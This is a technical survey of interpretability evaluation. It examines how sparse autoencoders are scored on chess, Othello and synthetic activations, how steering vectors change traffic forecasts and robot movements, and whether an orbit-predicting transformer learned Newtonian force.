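The first score, coverage, asks whether the SAE has a single latent for each property. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it ever takes. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the resulting yes-or-no signal for latent $i$, and let $G$ be the list of properties:

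$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

For each property, the formula takes the F1 of the latent and threshold that predict it best, then averages these scores over all properties. F1 is twice the number of positions where the latent is on and the property is true, divided by the sum of the number where the latent is on and the number where the property is true. The following invented example has three properties and 1,000 positions.

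| Property | Positions where it is true | Positions where the best latent is on | Positions where both hold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My knight is on f3 | 200 | 180 | 150 | 300/380 = 0.79 |
| Their pawn is on e5 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 80/140 = 0.57 |
| My bishop is on c4 | 50 | 100 | 15 | 30/150 = 0.20 |

Coverage is the average of the last column, 0.52.

The second score, board reconstruction, asks whether all the latents together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent that predicts a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property is true whenever at least one of its high-precision latents is on:

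$$\hat{b}_g(h) = 1 \ \text{ if any high-precision latent for } g \text{ is on, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

They compute F1 for the whole predicted board and average over positions, again using the best threshold.

The coverage and reconstruction scores can differ a lot. In the example, the knight latent has a precision of 150/180, or 0.83, which is too low for it to be used in reconstruction. The pawn latent is always right when it is on, but it misses 60 positions. Suppose two more latents are each on in a different 30 of those 60 positions and nowhere else. Together, the three latents recover the pawn every time, but coverage counts only the best one, which scores 0.57. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents of this kind, which respond to a configuration such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3.

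The table gives the best results for the basic properties.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random-weight network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found something that the networks had learned, because the same procedure recovers almost nothing of the board from networks with random weights. They also missed some information in the activations, since a linear probe recovers nearly the whole board from them. This comparison favours the probe, which was trained with the labels. A separate breakdown in the paper gives lower chess scores for the best SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

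The Othello coverage figures need a correction. Cao and colleagues, who scored their own SAEs with the same code, noticed that the code ignores empty squares but still divides by 192 properties instead of 128, so no SAE can score above 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same ceiling, the average over the 128 scored properties is about 0.78, and the single latents are much better than the published figure suggests.

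The same arithmetic largely explains the 0.27 for the random-weight network. An Othello game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 53% of squares are occupied, half by each side. A latent that is always on would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.27, giving an F1 of about 0.42, or 0.28 after the division by 192. So a score of 0.27 requires hardly any information about the board.

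Karvonen and colleagues also excluded pieces on their starting squares from the score. Early in a chess game, most pieces haven't moved, so the move number alone reveals much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the position, reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.52 when these pieces counted and 0.01 when they didn't.

Some of the strategy properties still have this problem. The best latent for "I have both bishops" has an F1 of 0.86 on the trained network, but still 0.81 on the random-weight network. For "I am in check", the scores are 1.00 and 0.13, which is much better evidence that the SAE found something the network had learned.

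### What the list of properties leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the properties they chose. A latent that fires exactly when a pawn is on e4 and a knight is on f3 might be a real unit of the network's computation. But if the knight is on f3 in 200 positions and the pawn is also on e4 in 80 of them, the latent's F1 for the knight is only 160/280, or 0.57, so it would rate as a mediocre knight detector under the coverage metric.

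One of the latents they inspected seemed to detect a knight on e2 or e7. They suggest that it may detect an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. This is a single condition from the point of view of the player to move, but it covers two squares when they are named from white's side of the board. As with the black and white labels in Othello, the researchers could not tell from the position which description the network uses.

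A low score can also be due to the network rather than the SAE. For "I can fork two major pieces", the best latent had an F1 of 0.38, but even the linear probe reached only 0.68. The network may not represent forks linearly, or at all, in which case the SAE has no direction to find.

### Choosing a training method with these scores

Karvonen and colleagues used the scores to judge a new way of training SAEs, called p-annealing. The standard penalty, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, adds up the sizes of the latents, although the aim is to keep the number of active latents low. One latent with a value of 4 costs the same as four latents with a value of 1. The penalty also pushes every active latent below the value that would reconstruct best, a problem known as shrinkage. P-annealing replaces the penalty with

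$$\lambda_s \sum_i z_i^{\,p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step. With $p = 0.5$, the single latent costs $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the four small ones still cost 4, so the SAE has a reason to prefer the single latent. As $p$ approaches 0, the penalty approaches a simple count of active latents.

Training with a low $p$ from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The researchers therefore keep $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 0.2. Each change in $p$ would also change the overall strength of the penalty, so they adjust $\lambda$ at the same time:

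$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum z_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum z_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

The sums run over recent batches of activations, and the adjustment keeps the penalty on those batches the same before and after the change.

SAEs trained this way had better coverage than those trained with the standard penalty. They scored about the same as Gated SAEs, which compute separately which latents to use and how strongly, and which need 50% more computation each time they run. Dictionaries with 8,192 entries scored higher than those with 4,096 on the board measurements, coverage and reconstruction, but looked no better on the usual ones, loss recovered and L0.

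The scores have been less useful for comparing newer designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced an SAE that must reconstruct the activations from its first few latents alone, and also from progressively larger groups of latents. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. On the chess network, neither board score showed a significant difference between this design and four others, including p-annealing. The paper suggests that the network's small size may be partly responsible, because 150 active latents are many for a 512-dimensional space.

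### Activations built from known directions

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the network altogether. It generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, so the list of correct answers is complete. Earlier synthetic tests often used fewer than ten independent directions. SynthSAEBench includes directions that overlap, directions that tend to occur together, and directions that form a hierarchy, all of which researchers expect in language models.

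The benchmark first draws the directions $d_i$ at random and adjusts them to reduce their overlap. Only 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in this space, so some overlap always remains. The average direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. To produce one activation, the generator then goes through five steps:

1. It draws a random number $g_i$ for every direction from a normal distribution. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some directions tend to get high values together.
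2. It switches on direction $i$ if $g_i$ is above a threshold, which it sets so that the direction is active with a chosen probability $p_i$. These probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common direction to 0.0005 for the rarest.
3. It applies the hierarchy. Of the 16,384 directions, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each direction above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. If the parent were "animal", the children might be "dog" and "bird".
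4. It gives each active direction a strength $c_i$, which averages between 4 and 5. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
5. It adds everything together, along with a constant vector $b$:

$$h = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

About 34 directions are active in a typical activation. The SAE is trained on 200 million of these activations, without access to the directions themselves. It has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true directions, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs trained on language models to be too small as well.

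The main matching score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It compares every dictionary direction $w_j$ with every true direction $d_i$, pairs them off so that no direction appears in two pairs, and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j) \,\in\, \text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The one-to-one rule stops an SAE from scoring well by learning the same direction many times. Suppose the first dictionary direction has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 with two true directions, and the second has similarities of 0.7 and 0. Both are closest to the first true direction, but only one can be matched with it. Matching the first dictionary direction with it gives similarities of 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4. Matching the second with it gives 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.65. The score is the higher average, 0.65.

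The benchmark also measures whether latents are active at the right times, which MCC does not. It matches each latent with its closest true direction and computes an F1 score for how well the latent predicts when that direction is active. The table gives the average scores at an L0 of 25, from the benchmark's page, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*.

| SAE design | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
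|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (nested groups of latents) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK (keeps the strongest latents across a batch) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard (the $\lambda\|z\|_1$ penalty) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

A researcher who could see only the last column would choose Matching Pursuit, which has the worst F1, and would rank Matryoshka second from last. Repeated training runs differ by less than 0.005 on nearly all of these scores, so random variation doesn't explain the order. Changing L0 to 20 raises the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU to about 0.82 and lowers Matryoshka's slightly to 0.86.

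No design comes close to a perfect score, although the activations contain enough information for a high F1. Linear probes trained with the correct labels average 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs can have trouble even when concepts are directions, as they are here by construction. An SAE's poor performance on a language model therefore need not mean that the model represents concepts some other way, as people often suggest it might.

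However, no SAE of this size that is trained on reconstruction may be able to reach a perfect MCC. In a comment on the post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving a 4,096-entry dictionary the true activations and training only its directions. MCC reached about 0.87, which makes Matryoshka's 0.79 look better than it does against a perfect score of 1. Training presumably tilts the entries to make up for some of the 12,288 directions that don't fit in the dictionary, which lowers the reconstruction error but moves the entries away from the true directions.

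### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well with the wrong directions

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once. Matching Pursuit starts with the whole activation, $r_0 = h$, finds the dictionary direction $w$ with the largest projection onto it, and subtracts that part:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\, w$$

It then repeats this with the remainder until it has made 25 choices, if the L0 is 25. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that ordinary designs implicitly assume nearly perpendicular directions, so removing what one direction explains before choosing the next ought to help when directions overlap.

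Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of directions fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. Every other design explained less of the variance. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap. It chooses dictionary entries one at a time, and each choice depends on what the earlier ones left unexplained, so the dictionary can learn entries that fit these remainders even if they match no true direction.

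A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the true directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let an activation contain 5 units of each:

$$h = 5d_1 + 5d_2 = (8, 4)$$

Suppose Matching Pursuit has the correct dictionary and can pick two directions. The projection of $h$ onto each direction is 8, so it could start with either. If it picks $d_1$ first, it subtracts $(8, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 4)$. It then picks $d_2$, with a projection of 3.2, which leaves $(-1.92, 1.44)$. The remaining squared error is 7% of the squared length of $h$, and the estimated amounts are 8 and 3.2 instead of 5 and 5.

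If we replace $d_2$ with the false direction $(0, 1)$, the first choice is the same, and the second removes $(0, 4)$ completely. The wrong dictionary then has no error, so training would favour it. Training an ordinary SAE would not favour the wrong dictionary in this example, because the encoder can learn weights that recover the correct amounts, so the true directions also reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

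Other flexible encoders may have the same weakness. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's language model, search for better SAE designs on this benchmark. One successful idea was to refine the latents over a few steps after the first estimate. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents no longer tracked the true directions well.

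Together with other changes, the search raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin suspects that some of this improvement comes from fitting the design too closely to one synthetic dataset, and has not been able to confirm it on language models. A benchmark with known answers is easy to optimise for, so the F1 of 0.97 would be more convincing if the same design also did well on synthetic data with different settings.

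### Checking the scores themselves

Researchers can also use known directions to check whether the tests they use on language models measure what they should. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations and added a perfect one that contained the first 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths. Chanin then scored all 36 with synthetic versions of three common tests.

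One test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe that has learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. The researcher switches off the latents most closely associated with the clue and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten latents switched off, the usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more switched off, SAEs with better directions tended to score worse. Scores on a second test, which checks whether switching off latents damages one probe without damaging related ones, had almost no correlation with MCC at the test's usual setting.

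Sparse probing, which trains a probe on only a few latents and measures its accuracy, did better. Its scores had rank correlations with MCC between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved directions the SAE could be expected to learn. The test can identify a bad SAE but doesn't reliably distinguish a fair one from a good one. On the simplest tasks with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

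Two other common tests could not be checked this way. In one, a language model describes each latent in words, but the synthetic activations don't come from any text. In the other, researchers edit a fact in a model and look at its answers, but the synthetic activations don't feed into a model.

### A trained network or a complete list

The board-game test uses a real network whose features are only presumed, while the synthetic test has a complete list of features but no network. A low coverage score on chess might mean that the SAE missed a direction the network uses, or that the network doesn't use that direction. The second explanation can't apply to a low MCC on synthetic activations. But a high MCC doesn't show that trained networks produce activations of this form, and nobody knows how much overlap or hierarchy would be realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and present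 the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an SAE design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they may not.

That argument is good for rejecting designs but less useful for ranking them, because the ranking can depend on the settings. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the active directions vary much more widely, the standard SAE went from the lowest MCC to the highest.

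The synthetic design also can't test whether a direction affects a model's output, because the synthetic activations don't produce any. Their directions can be correct only as a description of how the activations were generated. With an Othello model, a researcher can change the activations along a dictionary direction and check the predicted moves against the rules.

The Matryoshka SAE is the best of five on the synthetic benchmark but indistinguishable from its competitors on chess. Its nested groups of latents are meant to capture hierarchy. Two-thirds of the synthetic directions belong to a hierarchy, whereas a list of pieces and squares has no general and specific levels, which may explain the difference in results. If so, whether a Matryoshka SAE is the right choice for a language model depends on how hierarchical the model's own concepts are, which neither benchmark measures.

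## Traffic forecasting: steering a predicted trajectory

Editing an Othello network's internal representation of the board has a yes-or-no result, because a predicted move is either legal on the edited board or not. Steering vectors are supposed to give finer control, with a larger push changing the output more. Testing this requires an output that varies by measurable amounts, such as the speed in a traffic forecast. A forecasting network receives the recent path of a car, cyclist or pedestrian, together with a map and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts that road user's positions at regular time steps. The predicted speed is the distance between successive positions divided by the time between them.

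In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) built steering vectors for transformers of this kind. Most of their measurements come from RedMotion, a network with 128 activations at each time step. They trained it on the Waymo Open Motion dataset, where it takes 1.1 seconds of past motion as input and predicts the next 8 seconds.

### Cutting motion into classes

A steering vector needs examples of opposites, and recorded motion comes without labels such as "fast" or "slow". Taş and Wagner therefore divided it into classes:

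- Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate from 25 to 50 km/h and high above that, with a separate class for moving backwards.
- Acceleration depends on how far the road user travelled compared with how far it would have gone at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 counts as decelerating and one above 1.1 as accelerating.
- Direction is straight if the changes in heading add up to less than 15 degrees, and otherwise left or right. Stationary road users have their own class.
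- Agent type separates vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

Linear probes trained to predict the speed class from RedMotion's activations were 94.5% accurate. A probe that always answered "low" would be about 62% accurate, because that share of the examples belongs to the low-speed class. Past speed is part of the network's input, as elapsed time was for the dropped ball, so the probe shows that the network preserves this information. That is less impressive than recovering a chessboard the network never saw.

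### From opposite examples to a vector

To build the speed vector, the researchers pair high-speed examples with low-speed ones and subtract their activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences. The researchers add this direction, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations.

A second version uses an SAE. The researchers encode both sets of activations, apply PCA to the differences between latents, and use the decoder to turn the result back into a direction in the network's own activations:

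$$v' = \text{PCA}(z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}}), \qquad v = W_{\text{out}}v' + b_{\text{out}}$$

The SAE isn't used after this step, so steering adds only about a millisecond to each prediction. The best SAE had 128 latents, which is far fewer than usual and no more than the number of activations.

### The calibration curve

Let $s(\alpha)$ be the predicted speed at strength $\alpha$. The relative change in speed, in per cent, is

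$$\Delta(\alpha) = 100 \times \frac{s(\alpha) - s(0)}{s(0)}$$

Plotting $\Delta$ against $\alpha$ gives a calibration curve. A politeness vector has no such curve because politeness has no agreed unit. Taş and Wagner examined changes of up to 50% in either direction. With the SAE-based vector, the curve was nearly straight and close to one-to-one, so a strength of −50 lowered the predicted speed by roughly 50%. The one-to-one ratio is convenient, but the straightness is more informative about the network, because anyone can change the ratio by multiplying the vector by a constant.

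They scored the curves with R-squared, Pearson correlation and the straightness index. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. The straightness index is the distance between the curve's endpoints divided by its length.

| Source of the speed vector | Pearson | R-squared | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA alone | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
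| PCA with an SAE | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| PCA with a convolutional SAE | 0.986 | 0.383 | 0.991 |
| PCA with a Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

A Koopman autoencoder learns a representation in which each time step follows from the previous one by a linear rule. Its vector has the best straightness score in the table and the worst R-squared. Both scores are calculated from exact speeds, so measurement error can't explain why they disagree.

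The R-squared is low because the two vectors work at different scales. The Koopman vector produces the same change in speed as the SAE vector at strengths about 100 times smaller. The R-squared of a best-fitting line would equal the square of the Pearson correlation, about 0.98 here, and could never be negative. The reported R-squared must therefore penalise the mismatch in scale, and Taş and Wagner attribute the low value to the range of strengths.

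The paper says that this range doesn't affect the straightness index, but it does if the paper computed the index on the raw axes. Suppose a curve runs from (−0.5, −50) through (0, −25) to (0.5, 50). It bends sharply, because the second half rises three times as much as the first. But the horizontal distances are so small that the curve is barely longer than the straight line between its ends, so the index is above 0.999. Multiplying all the strengths by 100 lowers the index to 0.968. The perfect 1.000 may therefore reflect the units more than the network. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the units, and by that measure the Koopman vector falls between the other PCA vector and the SAE vector.

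Scale also accounts for part of the SAE's advantage. With the SAE, R-squared rose from 0.969 to 0.984, but the squared correlation rose only from 0.976 to 0.986. The advantage depends on the SAE's size too. R-squared was 0.959 with 32 latents, lower than without an SAE, and 0.770 with 16. Taş and Wagner chose 128 latents because that size scored best on these same measures.

### A test on slower traffic

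A calibration curve should also help in choosing a steering strength in advance. Taş and Wagner tested this by simulating traffic that moves at half its normal speed. They kept the first half of each recorded future path and stretched it over the full 8 seconds, leaving the past motion unchanged. The network therefore had no information about the coming slowdown, and its average displacement error was 3.271 metres. This is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions for the best of the network's six predicted paths.

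On the calibration curve, a 50% reduction corresponds to a strength of −50. At that strength the error fell to 1.174 metres, compared with 1.685 at −30 and 1.808 at −70. However, slightly fewer predictions missed the actual path altogether at −30.

This supports the calibration, but it doesn't show that steering is a good way to correct the forecasts. The researchers could have kept the first half of each path the network normally predicts and stretched it, as they had done with the recordings. That correction needs no access to the activations, and the paper doesn't compare steering with it.

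### What else the speed vector contains

The results are weaker evidence of a separate concept of speed because the speed vector points in nearly the same direction as others. The plain speed and acceleration vectors are only 11.5 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.98, and the speed vector is 10.9 degrees from the agent-type vector, which points from pedestrians to vehicles. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

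Taş and Wagner expected this overlap, because accelerating road users end up going faster and vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But the overlap also means we can't tell from a straight calibration curve which of these concepts the vector represents. If someone had mislabelled the agent-type vector as "speed", the curve would probably have looked much the same. The plain and SAE versions of the speed vector both control speed almost linearly, yet they are 19.7 degrees apart, further than the plain speed vector is from the plain acceleration vector.

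The choice of examples probably contributes to the overlap. Pedestrians in the dataset average about 1.5 m/s (5 km/h), so they fall in the low-speed class. Nearly everything above 50 km/h must be a vehicle. Subtracting slow examples from fast ones therefore also subtracts many pedestrians from vehicles.

The vector built from low and moderate speeds gave an R-squared of 0.987. When Taş and Wagner instead built it from moderate and high speeds, two classes that should contain almost no pedestrians, R-squared fell to −0.734 and the correlation to 0.355. If the network represented speed along a single direction, we might expect either pair to reveal it. The failure could have a simpler cause, such as too few high-speed examples, but it fits the suspicion that the low-to-moderate vector partly separates types of road user.

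Overlap might also explain a result with the direction vector, which points from left turns to right turns. In one example, steering a left-turning car further left made it go faster, and steering it strongly to the right brought it to a stop. Taş and Wagner suggest that the car sped up because drivers accelerate out of a curve, and that it stopped because the push to the right cancelled the original turn and made the car's past look stationary. The direction vector also lies 122.6 degrees from the speed vector, so moving along it means moving towards lower speed, which would produce the same pattern.

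In another example, raising a car's speed before a right turn also changed its route. The new route still fitted the lanes, so the change could be a sensible adjustment or an unwanted side effect. A plot of speed alone would not show the change. Researchers could test for such effects more fully by using the predicted positions to plot heading and acceleration, as well as speed, against the strength of every vector.

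### Whether a good probe predicts good steering

Taş and Wagner argue that precise steering requires activations in which a probe can separate the classes. To support this, they compare their first RedMotion network with a second, which they trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset with the same lengths of past and future motion.

| Training data | Probe accuracy for speed | R-squared of the plain speed vector |
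|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 0.753 | 0.275 |
| Waymo | 0.945 | 0.969 |

Two networks are weak evidence for a general link, especially because the datasets differ in other ways. In Argoverse 2, 24% of the examples move backwards, compared with 4% in Waymo. The researchers also built the Argoverse vector from low and moderate speeds because low and high speeds gave poor results. The resulting vector could not reduce speed by more than 3%, so they scored it over a chosen range of strengths instead of the range from −50% to 50%.

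A comparison within the Waymo network suggests the opposite. Probes were similarly accurate after each of the three modules that process past motion, but the steering vector had an R-squared of 0.654 after the first module and 0.984 after the third. Scale may again exaggerate the difference, since the correlations were 0.959 and 0.993, but steering was clearly less precise after the first module.

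*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence for the link. World action models predict what a robot's camera will see and how the robot should move. The researchers disturbed the robot's starting position or its camera, then checked whether a flat boundary could separate the activations of normal runs from those of disturbed runs. They first reduced the activations to three dimensions, because a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. They found clear separation in two models, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but little in a third, LingBot-VA.

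They then steered the activations towards those of normal runs. One method added a fixed vector, and the other adjusted the steering to the current activations. The table gives the average share of simulated tasks completed when the camera images were noisy.

| Model | Separation | No steering | Fixed vector | Adjusted steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Clear | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
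| DiT4DiT | Clear | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Weak | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Across tasks and models, steering produced larger gains where separation was better. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because LingBot-VA started with a higher success rate and so had less room to improve. That can't explain why the fixed vector made it perform worse, however. LingBot-VA's steering vectors also relied on groups of similar tasks found in Cosmos-Policy, because no such groups appeared in LingBot-VA.

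The range of useful strengths was narrow even in Cosmos-Policy. Average success under camera noise peaked at 67.4% with a strength of 0.1, fell to 32.6% at 0.15 and was zero at 0.2. Doubling the strength can therefore make an effective steering vector useless, which is a good reason to publish results for every strength tested.

### Measuring what a robot does

Steering a robot is harder to evaluate than steering a forecast, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They looked for neurons whose output weights favoured words such as "slow" or "high", and held those neurons at a constant value.

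On a physical robot arm, steering with the "low" neurons reduced the maximum height at which the arm carried a toy, and steering with the "slow" neurons shortened its predicted movements. Steering with the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to no steering, a difference the labels did not indicate. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

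In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they tried this method on another model. They wanted a simulated arm to lift objects either no more than 10 centimetres or at least 20. Neuron steering met the 10-centimetre maximum in about 74% of runs and the 20-centimetre minimum in none.

Their own method trains a linear probe to predict the lift from the activations, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. If the prediction is above the limit $y_{\max}$, they add the smallest vector that brings it back:

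$$u = (y_{\max} - \hat{y})\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

Since $w \cdot u = y_{\max} - \hat{y}$, the probe's new prediction is exactly $y_{\max}$. This doesn't guarantee the actual lift, so the researchers measured it separately. The robot stayed within both limits much more often than without steering and still completed most of its tasks. But directly limiting the commanded movements also worked well and needs no interpretability method.

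Exact measurements can support opposite conclusions if researchers summarise them differently. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated arm move faster. On one group of tasks, strong neuron steering lowered its average speed from 17.5 to 11.9 centimetres per second, but a second measure, which counts only movement faster than 20 centimetres per second, rose from 3.6 to 6.2. Neither result shows that the arm did its job faster, because success across all four groups of tasks fell from 71.37% to 1.8%.

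Babu and colleagues also trained a controller that adjusts the steering as the robot moves, which raised average success to 76.12%. But average speed stayed within about 0.2 centimetres per second of the unsteered speed in every group, so the steering had little effect that could interfere with the tasks. The controller did better on a separate benchmark, where speed rose from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and success from 40% to 48.9%.

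A robot's path can also show that an interpretation of its activations is wrong. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes transferring activations from one task into a model working in a new scene. The robot repeated the original task's path at the same coordinates. Someone who knew only that the transfer had changed the robot's behaviour might have concluded that the activations represented the task's goal.

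Researchers have begun to apply SAEs to networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) found that changing individual latents produced steady changes in sideways movement, curvature and braking. Groups of latents also identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, but this is weak evidence of discovery because the network receives the intended route as an input. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) suppressed latents associated with driving errors and improved scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. These gains show that the latents affect the plan, but they don't confirm the latents' labels, because changing a latent labelled "red light" could improve the traffic-light score simply by making the car brake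 more often.

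## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions and the law of gravity

A traffic forecast has a measurable output, but no exact law says where a driver will go next. A planet's orbit does have one. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and the planet,

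$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law applies to falling objects and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses tell us nothing.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits had also learned Newton's mechanics. The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets. It received positions a week or six months apart, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and predicted the next position. On new solar systems, its R-squared was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

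### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe examines what a network learns easily, whereas a linear probe reads its activations. A few examples can fit many rules, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules over others. If a network organises orbits by their physical state, then after a little further training (fine-tuning) on a new quantity that depends on the state, its predictions should also depend on the state.

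The simplest case in the paper is an object that moves along a row of five positions, starting at position 1. The input is a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 move sequences accordingly.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network to predict these labels.
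3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in total, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

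A network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly, because it gives the same answer whenever the state is the same, but it never distinguishes between different states. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect network would give them different answers in only half the datasets. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

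The transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top-ranked move was always legal. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63), so it may partly group boards by their legal moves, which are all it needed for its original task.

The Othello scores are hard to interpret, however, because a transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on 20 million games did not help. Yet the same training raised accuracy from 75% to 96% when the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict which colour had more discs, which also depends on the board. The discrepancy may be partly because the probe used only openings of up to ten moves.

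For orbits, the state is six numbers that describe the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses. States are almost never identical, so Vafa and colleagues measured similarity instead. Each of the 100 datasets had a different random linear function of the six numbers as its target. For every pair of inputs, they calculated how closely the fine-tuned networks' predictions agreed:

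$$I(x, x') = -\,\text{average over } D \text{ of } \big(m_D(x) - m_D(x')\big)^2$$

They compared this with the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. The results did not match. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

### Asking the network for the force

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true force vectors as examples. It predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

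| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \times \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. When an oracle received the true state and the same examples, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

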